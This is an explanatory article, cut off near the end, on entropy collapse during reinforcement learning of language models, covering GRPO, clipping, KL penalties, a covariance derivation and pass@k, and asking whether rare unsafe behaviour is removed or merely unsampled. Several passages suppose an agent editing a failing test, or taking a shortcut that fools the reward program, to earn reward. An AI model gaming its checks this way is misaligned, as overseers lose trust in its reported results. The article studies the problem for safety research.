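# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning of language models, and what it does to rare unsafe behaviour

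## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and what policy entropy measures

Entropy collapse is a sharp fall in the randomness of a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. During this training, the model produces many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The randomness often drops close to zero early in a run, and from then on the model gives nearly the same answer to a given prompt every time. Researchers have mostly worried about this because a model that stops trying different answers stops finding better ones. It also matters for safety because standard training penalises only the bad behaviour that appears during training, and very little appears once the model has narrowed to a few habits.

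### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model then samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The notation $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ means the probability of token $y_t$ given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights.

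A rollout is one complete output that the policy samples during training. For a mathematics problem, it is the whole chain of reasoning and the final answer. For an agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, it is a whole episode. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual structure of an episode: at each turn the model writes some reasoning, takes an action such as calling an external tool, and receives an observation from the environment, until it gives the final answer in the last turn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a length of 10 to 100 steps per episode. The update trains the model only on the reasoning and tool calls it wrote, not on the tools' replies.

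The reward is a number that scores a rollout. When the aim is to match human preferences, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements. Much of the work on entropy instead uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the result. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 to a mathematics answer equivalent to the known one and −1 to anything else. A fixed rule avoids the common problem of policies learning to exploit a reward model's flaws.

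But a check like this covers only the end of the rollout. The same is true for many agents. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, only the final token of an episode receives a reward. A rollout that reaches the right result by a method its developers would strongly object to therefore gets the same reward as one that uses an acceptable method, unless someone adds a check on the method.

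### Turning a group of rollouts into a signal

A raw reward is hard to use on its own. A score of 1 on a problem that the policy always solves is no news, and a score of 1 on a problem that it nearly always fails is. So algorithms work with an advantage, which is how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gets it by brute force. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and these $G$ rollouts form a group. Rollout $i$, with reward $R_i$, then has the advantage

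$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two correct ones with reward 1 and six wrong ones with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 gives the same advantages, because this normalisation cancels the change. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that every token in a rollout typically receives the same advantage. A mistake in the middle of a correct answer therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

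If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the learning signal as disagreement between rollouts. The chance that a group contains both successes and failures is $1-\mu^G-(1-\mu)^G$, where $\mu$ is the probability that one rollout is correct and $G$ is the group size. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to analyse group size. For a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time, only about a third of groups of eight contain any signal. Larger groups are more likely to contain a signal, but they take more computing time. *DAPO* samples 16 rollouts per prompt, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 4 to 8 as typical for agents, whose episodes take a lot of computation.

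Some training methods omit the division by the standard deviation. This division inflates advantages on questions where nearly all the rollouts get the same result. For example, a lone correct answer among eight gets +2.65, while each correct answer gets +1.00 when four of the eight are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, but notes that removing it gives less weight to very hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the valuable ones. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained with advantages computed by subtracting only the mean.

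### The update

Training aims to raise the expected reward: the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's probability times its reward. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many outputs. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, walk through the standard way round the problem. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this substitution turns the impossible sum into an average over outputs that the policy itself samples. With the advantage in place of the raw reward, the policy-gradient update follows the direction

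$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The update raises the probability of each token the policy sampled if its rollout scored above average, and lowers it if the rollout scored below. In theory, the update is an average over every possible output, weighted by probability. A real training step has perhaps eight or sixteen rollouts per prompt, and an output that is not among them has no term in the average. Its probability can still change, because probabilities sum to one and all outputs depend on the same weights, but nothing in that step depends on whether the missing output was good or bad.

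Rollouts are expensive, so many systems take several updates from one batch of them; *DAPO* takes sixteen. By the later updates the policy has drifted away from the version that produced the data. PPO keeps track of the drift with a probability ratio, the token's probability now over its probability at sampling time:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

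The algorithm then maximises the average of a clipped objective, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced and which GRPO inherited:

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

When ε is 0.2, a common value, a token sampled at probability 0.10 loses its gradient once its probability rises above 0.12 if the rollout succeeded, or falls below 0.08 if it failed. Clipping acts only on movement that improves the objective, so a token from a successful rollout that has become less likely keeps its gradient. The probability can still move past the bound, because updates to other tokens can push it further. Some systems, including *Aryabhata 2*, set the upper bound further out than the lower one. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) takes a single update per batch, so the ratio is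 always 1 and clipping never happens.

GRPO in its original form also includes a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the objective subtracts a multiple β of

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

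where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty ties the policy to where it began, but more loosely for rare behaviour than one might expect, because the average runs over the current policy's outputs. Suppose the starting model gives some course of action a probability of 1%, and training deletes it and shares out the 1% in proportion among the rest. The divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. That is a very small charge for losing a behaviour completely.

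Many recent systems drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* omits it because a model that learns long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, and *Aryabhata 2* omits it because a second copy of the model did not fit in the memory of two graphics processors. But in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty made more errors as training went on when the reward came only at the end of an episode, although the penalty in those experiments tied the policy to a recent snapshot of itself rather than to a starting model.

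### What policy entropy measures

Entropy is a single number for how spread out a probability distribution is. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p_{t,j}$ for the probability of token $j$ at position $t$, the token entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, log $V$, when all tokens are equally likely.

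If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, their terms in the sum are about 0.095, 0.217 and 0.046, which gives an entropy of about 0.36 nats. If all three were equally likely, it would be 1.10. The 9% token contributes the most and the 1% token contributes little. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand would add less than 0.001 nats, so entropy barely distinguishes a very rare token from one with zero probability.

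Anyone running the model can change the sampling temperature $T$, which makes the same distribution flatter or sharper. The model divides every logit by $T$ before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
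| 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.703 | 0.222 | 0.074 | 0.77 |

Halving the temperature reduces the third token's probability from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000 without any training. The tokens stay in the same order of probability, and no token's probability reaches exactly zero at any positive temperature.

Policy entropy is the average of token entropy over the text that the policy produces. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, write it as

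$$H(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right]$$

Hao and colleagues instead average over all the tokens in a group of rollouts, so longer rollouts count for more. Either way, the average includes only positions that the policy reaches in its own samples. A position it rarely reaches adds almost nothing to the average, even if the policy is very uncertain there. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which follows a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats, associates low entropy with a policy that has stopped exploring and high entropy with incoherence.

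Entropy also varies widely from token to token, which the average doesn't show. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had the model Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems and measured the entropy at more than a million tokens. Just over half had entropy below 0.01 nats, roughly that of a two-way choice at odds of 770 to 1. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats. The near-certain tokens were mostly word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas. The most uncertain, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, were words like "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning can change direction. Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it only at the other tokens, which is decent evidence that forking tokens matter to the outcome.

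### Branches

Differences between whole outputs are usually more interesting than uncertainty at individual tokens. *PrAg-PO* (2026) distinguishes token entropy, which measures local uncertainty, from diversity, which is a property of whole sequences, and notes that the entropy of whole sequences is infeasible to compute. Counting distinct outputs is not a substitute, because even a very confident policy seldom repeats itself word for word, and most of the variation is phrasing. For example, a rollout of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about one in 23,000.

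The useful unit of analysis is the branch, a distinct course that an output or episode can take from a given point. In a geometry problem, one branch sets up coordinates and works through the algebra, and another looks for similar triangles. For an agent, a branch can be a tool action. A coding agent told to make a failing test pass can edit the faulty function or edit the test. If the reward program checks only that the test passes, both branches receive full reward. If it also detects tampering, the second branch is penalised, but only if some rollout takes it. A branch with a probability of 1% is absent from a group of eight rollouts 92% of the time.

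Most studies of entropy train models on mathematics, so applying their findings to unsafe tool actions is an inference. The difficulty of correcting rare outputs is general, though. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that the usual algorithms directly reduce the probability of a bad output only when the policy samples it, so rarer bad outputs receive fewer direct corrections. They add that a deployed model may face billions of queries, and at that scale a one-in-a-million failure happens thousands of times. If an agent sometimes took an unsafe branch at the start of training and never does by the end, training may have removed the branch, or the policy may only have stopped sampling it.

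## How far entropy falls during training, and why

When a model is trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it usually loses most of its entropy in the first few hundred updates. Agent training varies more. In some runs entropy only falls, and in others it falls and then rises sharply. Some short calculus explains whether entropy rises or falls in both settings. It also explains why low entropy is poor evidence about safety, since entropy falls both when training rewards an answer the model already favours and when it penalises a rare bad one.

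### What happens in actual runs

In early 2025, *DAPO* reported training Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with unmodified PPO and GRPO. Entropy dropped quickly, and the sampled responses in some groups became nearly identical, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from those groups. The first GRPO run scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, while DeepSeek had reached 47 with the same base model. The paper also attributed the 17-point gap to noisy rewards and general instability, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of low entropy alone.

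Xu and colleagues measured the fall in entropy on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its entropy started at about 0.25 nats, the entropy of a two-way choice at odds of 13 to 1, so the model was already fairly sure of most tokens. Entropy dropped sharply within 50 steps and then settled near zero. They ran the experiment once with eight updates per batch of rollouts and once with one, and the two entropy curves were nearly the same. Clipping never acts with only one update per batch, so it can't be the root cause of collapse.

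Most of the fall in entropy tends to come early in training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four open families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in test score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 90%. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes another GRPO run in which entropy was largely gone after about 175 steps and the test score levelled off around the same time. Step counts from different papers aren't directly comparable, because some count single updates and others count batches of rollouts.

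Data on agents is sparser and more mixed. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained the search agent mentioned earlier, and its entropy fell to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became more similar, their rewards converged, and learning stalled. This was a single run, and Verma logged only the endpoints and interpolated the curve between them.

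In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents with GRPO and a related algorithm, GIGPO, on two simulated tasks. In AlfWorld, the agent does household chores in a text world, and in WebShop, it searches for a product and buys it. Entropy fell at first, as it does in training on mathematics, but then it rose steeply and subsided in cycles that continued through training. Reward often stalled or dropped during the rises. Verma's interpolated line can't rule out cycles of this kind, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

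### Does entropy predict performance?

Cui and colleagues plotted test score against entropy over the course of each run and found that the same simple curve fitted every one:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is the test score, $H$ is the policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. The score rises as entropy falls, and since entropy can't go below zero, the curve predicts a ceiling of $b - a$, the score at $H = 0$. If $a$ were 0.2 and $b$ were 0.7, an entropy of 0.5 nats would correspond to a score of 37%, 0.1 nats to 48%, and zero to 50%. A run that had reached 0.1 nats could then gain only about two more percentage points, however long it continued.

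Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. Three algorithms (GRPO, RLOO and PRIME) produced the same curve for the 7-billion-parameter model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the curve's constants varied smoothly with model size, so small models could help predict the ceiling of a larger one.

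However, a good fit doesn't mean that losing entropy causes the gain, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will lie close to some smooth curve. The fit is also weak evidence that the curve is exponential. Over the range that Xu and colleagues observed, from 0.25 nats down to zero, $e^H$ is nearly the same as $1 + H$, so a straight line would fit almost as well. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives the exponential form some theoretical support by deriving an approximation of the same shape, but the derivation requires a target policy that always earns full reward and a learning rate that follows a particular exponential schedule.

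Cui and colleagues restricted the law to training without any intervention on entropy, and they warned that it may not be universal, since other groups had seen different patterns with other starting models or with data from other policies. Later experiments support this caution and suggest that a model can improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dipped at first, then returned to that value and fluctuated around it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed.

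Jin and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average score on each of seven benchmarks. Lower entropy was strongly associated with higher scores on only one, the coding test LiveCodeBench, where the correlation was −0.89. The correlation was +0.42 on AIME 2024, +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.09 on the other four.

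*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, November 2026) supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on six objectives. The objectives' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. An objective called GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard benchmark, against 77.2% for the best objective. They trained each model only once per objective, so small differences between objectives could be noise.

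The law is best read as describing one training recipe run without changes. Its ceiling is the predicted score at which that recipe will stop improving, and a different recipe applied to the same model can do better. In every case $R$ was a score on mathematics or code, so the law cannot be used to estimate how often a policy will do something unsafe.

### The derivation

Part of the fall in entropy comes from the model succeeding more often. Yu and colleagues found that, for every trained model they compared, tokens in failed rollouts had higher average entropy than tokens in successful ones. The difference mostly remained when they compared rollouts on the same questions. Policy entropy averages over both kinds of rollout. If successful rollouts average 0.2 nats per token and failed ones 0.4, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 80% lowers policy entropy from 0.36 to 0.24 nats, even though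 the average for each kind is unchanged.

The rest comes from changes at individual tokens, and Cui and colleagues give a formula for these. Take one position in the text, where token $a$ has probability $p_a$ and logit $z_a$. An update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. Raising every logit equally does nothing after the softmax, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

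$$\Delta p_a \approx p_a\,(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}), \qquad \overline{\Delta z} = \sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b$$

Entropy is $-\sum_a p_a \log p_a$. Differentiating it gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a (1 + \log p_a)\,\Delta p_a = -\sum_a \log p_a\,\Delta p_a$$

where the 1 drops out because the probabilities must still sum to one, so their changes sum to zero. Substituting the first line into the second gives

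$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a p_a \log p_a\,(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z}) = -\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\log p_a,\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

The covariance measures whether a token's probability and the change in its logit tend to be high together. If training mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If unlikely tokens gain instead, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

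The logit changes depend on the training algorithm. The simplest case is the natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy-gradient update that changes each logit in proportion to the token's advantage. In the earlier example, the three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the entropy is 0.36 nats. If one token has an advantage of 1 and the others have an advantage of 0, the covariance is $p_a(\log p_a + H)$, where $p_a$ is the rewarded token's probability and $H$ is the entropy. If that token has an advantage of −1 instead, the covariance changes sign.

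| Probability of the token | Its log-probability | Covariance if rewarded | Entropy if rewarded | Entropy if penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.105 | +0.227 | falls | rises |
| 0.09 | −2.408 | −0.185 | rises | falls |
| 0.01 | −4.605 | −0.042 | rises | falls |

The approximation is good for small steps. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.0222 nats, close to the formula's estimate of 0.0227.

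*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy, and raises entropy if it is below. This threshold is 0.70 in this example and is closer to 1 for a more certain policy.

The last cell of the table is awkward for safety because entropy can fall by the same amount whether or not training removes an unsafe action. If the 1% token begins an unsafe action and training correctly penalises it, entropy falls. Removing the token completely, and sharing out its probability in proportion, lowers entropy from 0.358 to 0.305 nats. But rewarding the first token until its probability reaches 0.92 also lowers entropy to 0.305 nats, and this reduces the unsafe token's probability only from 1% to 0.8%.

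### Why the fall wins

Some updates raise entropy and others lower it, but the net effect is a fall, perhaps because likely tokens appear in rollouts far more often than unlikely ones. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method for stabilising entropy, makes roughly this argument. Most tokens in a successful rollout are ones the policy already favoured, and GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. The many likely tokens therefore concentrate the distribution, and the few surprising tokens that would have spread it out have little effect.

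Frequency alone can't fully explain the fall in entropy, though. Under the ordinary policy gradient, sampling one token with a positive advantage raises that token's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. In the three-token example, with an advantage of 1 and a very small step size, a sample of the first token lowers entropy by 0.04 times the step size. A sample of the second raises it by 0.37 times the step size, and a sample of the third by 0.23. The rare tokens have much larger effects per sample, but multiplying each effect by the token's probability gives −0.036, +0.033 and +0.002, which cancel except for rounding. Luo and colleagues prove in the same paper that they cancel exactly for any distribution.

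If advantages were unrelated to how likely each token was, entropy would stay level on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses the covariance formula to reach the same conclusion, that training on random rewards should leave entropy unchanged.

Real rewards, unlike random ones, tend to favour tokens that already have high probability, because a pre-trained model usually gives higher probability to steps that lead to correct answers. This makes the covariance between probability and advantage positive, so entropy falls. Cui and colleagues grouped prompts by difficulty and found higher covariances on easy prompts, where the model's high-probability answers are usually correct, than on hard ones, which supports this explanation. On this explanation, entropy falls fastest on prompts that the model mostly answered correctly before training.

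This suggests that training can also make a policy more certain of unsafe actions, although nobody in these studies measured any. If the policy strongly favours an approach that usually earns reward, the covariance is positive and training makes the policy more certain of that approach, whether it is an acceptable way of doing the task or a shortcut that fools the reward program.

### How well the formula matches real training

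The derivation assumes that each token in each context has its own logit, which training can adjust independently. In a real model, all the logits depend on the same weights, so changing one logit changes many others. The formula also keeps only first-order terms, so it is reliable only for small updates.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the covariance within groups tracks the change in entropy at each step. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using one update per batch, and treated each whole response as a single action. The two curves followed each other closely, with large values early in training that then settled lower. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which fits the steady decline in entropy.

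They also found that a few tokens account for much of the effect. In the first training step, the covariance term averaged 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%. Two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, therefore limit the updates to these high-covariance tokens.

Xu and colleagues used a related formula to estimate how much each token's update raised or lowered entropy, and called the sum of these estimates entropy flow. In ordinary GRPO, the updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it. Entropy flow was strongly negative during the first 50 steps, when measured entropy was falling quickly, and approached zero once entropy had levelled off.

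Two later tests of the covariance formula seem to disagree. Yu and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints and found that the formula predicted the direction of the entropy change 95.5% of the time, excluding a run that had broken down. Jin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between covariance terms and measured changes in entropy. They point out that the theory assumes plain gradient descent, which practical training doesn't use.

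The two results probably concern different parts of the argument. The first part predicts the change in entropy from the changes in logits. It is little more than calculus, so it should hold whenever the changes are small. Yu and colleagues tested this part by computing their prediction over the full vocabulary. The second part, which predicts the logit changes from the advantages, is much weaker. Most systems use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales every gradient according to its history, and the shared weights distort the changes further. The covariance of advantage and log-probability therefore reasonably explains why entropy tends to fall, but it does not reliably predict how far entropy will fall in a given training step.

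### Settings that speed or slow the fall

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the problem set released with *DAPO*, and varied the training set-up to find out what affects entropy. The three settings that mattered were the clipping thresholds, the number of updates per batch, and the diversity of the training data.

*DAPO* points out that clipping restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With the usual threshold of 0.2, a token sampled at probability 0.01 loses its upward gradient once its probability exceeds 0.012. A token sampled at 0.90 would lose it only above 1.08, which is impossible. The upper bound therefore mainly holds back unlikely tokens, whose growth raises entropy. In the *DAPO* runs, tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2.

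The experiments match this reasoning. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper threshold to 0.28, a change known as clip-higher, entropy no longer collapsed and even increased. When they raised the lower threshold to 0.28, penalties could push unlikely tokens down further within a batch, and entropy collapsed more severely than in any other setting. Tightening the lower threshold to 0.12 made the collapse milder than with the default. Removing clipping also left entropy higher than with the default, which suggests that the upper bound reduces entropy more than the lower bound preserves it.

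Reusing each batch of rollouts for two or four updates instead of one made entropy fall faster with default clipping and rise faster with clip-higher. The extra updates increased rewards on the training problems but added less than one percentage point to average scores on held-out mathematics tests.

This seems to conflict with the result from Xu and colleagues, whose curves for one and eight updates were nearly identical. The learning rate may explain the difference. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used a learning rate nearly three times as high for runs with a single update, while Jin and colleagues changed only the number of updates.

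Less diverse training data also led to lower entropy. Jin and colleagues compared random subsets of the data with subsets of the same size chosen by a clustering method, which they expected to be less varied. The clustered subsets led to lower entropy at every size but one, and smaller subsets led to lower entropy than larger ones. Accuracy fell much less, and a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000. Developers could therefore narrow a model's behaviour considerably without seeing it in the accuracy score. The experiment covered only mathematics, but if the same holds for agents, training on a small set of similar tasks should narrow their behaviour faster than training on a varied set.

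In the same study, Jin and colleagues trace collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the covariance formula. Most tokens in any rollout had high probability under the policy, so rewarding them in successful rollouts concentrates the distribution, while penalising them in failed rollouts spreads it out. Penalising rare tokens does lower entropy, as the table shows, but they make up a small part of a failed rollout. Jin and colleagues could therefore control entropy by changing the weight of positive-advantage tokens in the update.

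Low entropy also made the model's confidence less informative about whether its answers were correct. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. When Jin and colleagues deliberately lowered entropy further, the model became more overconfident.

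### A loop that feeds itself

Once entropy starts falling, the fall becomes harder to reverse. Luo and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a more concentrated policy samples fewer surprising tokens. Rewarding surprising tokens is one of the main ways an update can raise entropy, so the next batch contains fewer updates that raise it, and the policy concentrates further. The loop can also run in reverse. If surprising tokens get enough extra weight, entropy rises and the policy samples more of them, which sustains the recovery.

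Their analysis suggests that the upward and downward pushes on entropy nearly cancel. For long rollouts, the remainder is a small fraction of the total, and it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the rollout's length. This result depends on simplifying assumptions about how tokens and advantages relate. If it is even approximately right, it would explain why moving one clipping threshold from 0.20 to 0.28 is enough to make entropy rise instead of collapse.

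The fall in entropy slows and then stops because the policy has mostly stopped learning. As rollouts become alike, fewer groups of them contain any learning signal. Verma observes that falling entropy and vanishing advantages are two measurements of the same failure.

### Why an agent's entropy can rise again

The covariance rule also covers the eruptions that Li and colleagues observed, even though they look like an exception. In those cases, the assumption that training can adjust each logit separately does not hold.

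An agent first has to learn the format of its tools, such as the exact syntax of a call. Early in the runs, the share of valid actions rose sharply and soon levelled off. Probability moved from many different malformed outputs to a much smaller set of valid ones, and entropy fell. This phase was shorter for a model that had already learned the format before reinforcement learning.

By then, the model represents successful and failed episodes in very similar ways. Li and colleagues found that its internal representations of the two overlapped heavily, more so than in other language-model tasks. Similar representations produce similar gradients, so an update that makes a failed episode less likely also makes successful ones less likely.

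They express this with a number $c_j$ for each episode $j$ in a group, which measures how closely its gradient aligns with those of the whole group on average. After a small update, the average log-probability of the group changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j\, c_j$$

Suppose a group has two successes with advantage +1 and two failures with advantage −1. If $c_j$ is 0.2 for each success and 0.5 for each failure, the advantage-weighted sum is −0.6. The group as a whole becomes less likely, and the successes may become less likely too. In the actual runs, the log-probabilities of both correct and valid episodes fell. On WebShop with a small Llama model, interference from failed episodes was considerably stronger just before an eruption than just after it.

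Valid episodes were likely at this stage but were losing probability, so the covariance between log-probability and its change turned negative and entropy rose. The policy then sampled more varied episodes, whose gradients interfered less. Successful episodes recovered, and the policy concentrated on them again, which restored the conditions for another eruption.

In mathematics, where a rollout is a single answer without tool calls, Li and colleagues say entropy usually collapses and stays low. Their explanation for why agents differ rests on correlation and a few small models, so it may not apply to much larger agents. Still, low entropy early in an agent's training does not guarantee low entropy later.

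Li and colleagues also sampled 1,024 episodes at different checkpoints and found that repeated sentences and hallucinations, such as selecting product attributes that weren't on the web page, became more common during the eruptions, when entropy was high. Some of these patterns persisted and accumulated from one cycle to the next. The study didn't look for unsafe actions, but a flatter distribution tends to give more probability to rare actions. An unsafe branch that had disappeared from an agent's rollouts could plausibly return during an eruption, and training might then reinforce it if it earned a reward.

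## Low entropy and lost coverage are different things

A policy can take several distinct branches with almost no entropy, or follow the same plan in every output despite having plenty of it. For safety, it matters which branches a policy can still reach, and the rare ones barely affect entropy because it is an average. Researchers have measured this more directly on mathematics problems, by sampling a model hundreds or thousands of times per problem. They found that a model often loses some of its rare correct answers during training, though how many it loses depends heavily on the task and the training recipe.

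### Pass@k and coverage

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs passes the check. If a single output passes with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice nobody knows $p$. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard estimator: draw $n$ outputs, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ that pass, and compute

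$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ outputs with no correct output. With ten outputs, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. A benchmark's score is the average pass@$k$ over its problems.

The ranking of two models can reverse as $k$ grows. Suppose a starting model solves every problem in a benchmark 2% of the time, and a trained model solves half of them 90% of the time and the rest never. The trained model scores 45% to the starting model's 2% at $k=1$, but 50% to its 99% at $k=256$.

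The same arithmetic applies to the coverage of branches. A branch needs a probability of roughly $3/k$ to have a 95% chance of appearing in $k$ samples, which is 1.2% for 256 samples and 0.04% for 8,192. The probability of a branch that drops out of coverage has therefore fallen below some level, but not necessarily to near zero.

Coverage also depends on the sampler. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens that together make up at least 95% of the probability. In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the sampler applies the temperature first, as is usual, the top token rises to 0.98 and top-p discards the other two. A branch that the policy takes 9% of the time then never appears, however many samples anyone draws. These settings are reasonable for testing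 mathematics but would be a poor choice for finding rare unsafe actions.

Pass@k is also a coarse measure of coverage. If a policy can solve a problem in four ways and training removes three of them, pass@k hardly changes. Like the reward, it doesn't measure how an output passed the check.

### How entropy misleads in both directions

Token entropy is local. The diversity of whole outputs depends on how the token choices add up over a full rollout, and coverage depends on which distinct branches they lead to. Yu and colleagues connect the three by splitting the entropy of successful, validly reasoned outputs into two parts:

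$$H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y\mid Z)$$

Here $Y$ is the output and $Z$ is the solution method it uses. $H(Z)$ measures the variety of methods, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ measures the variety of wording within one method.

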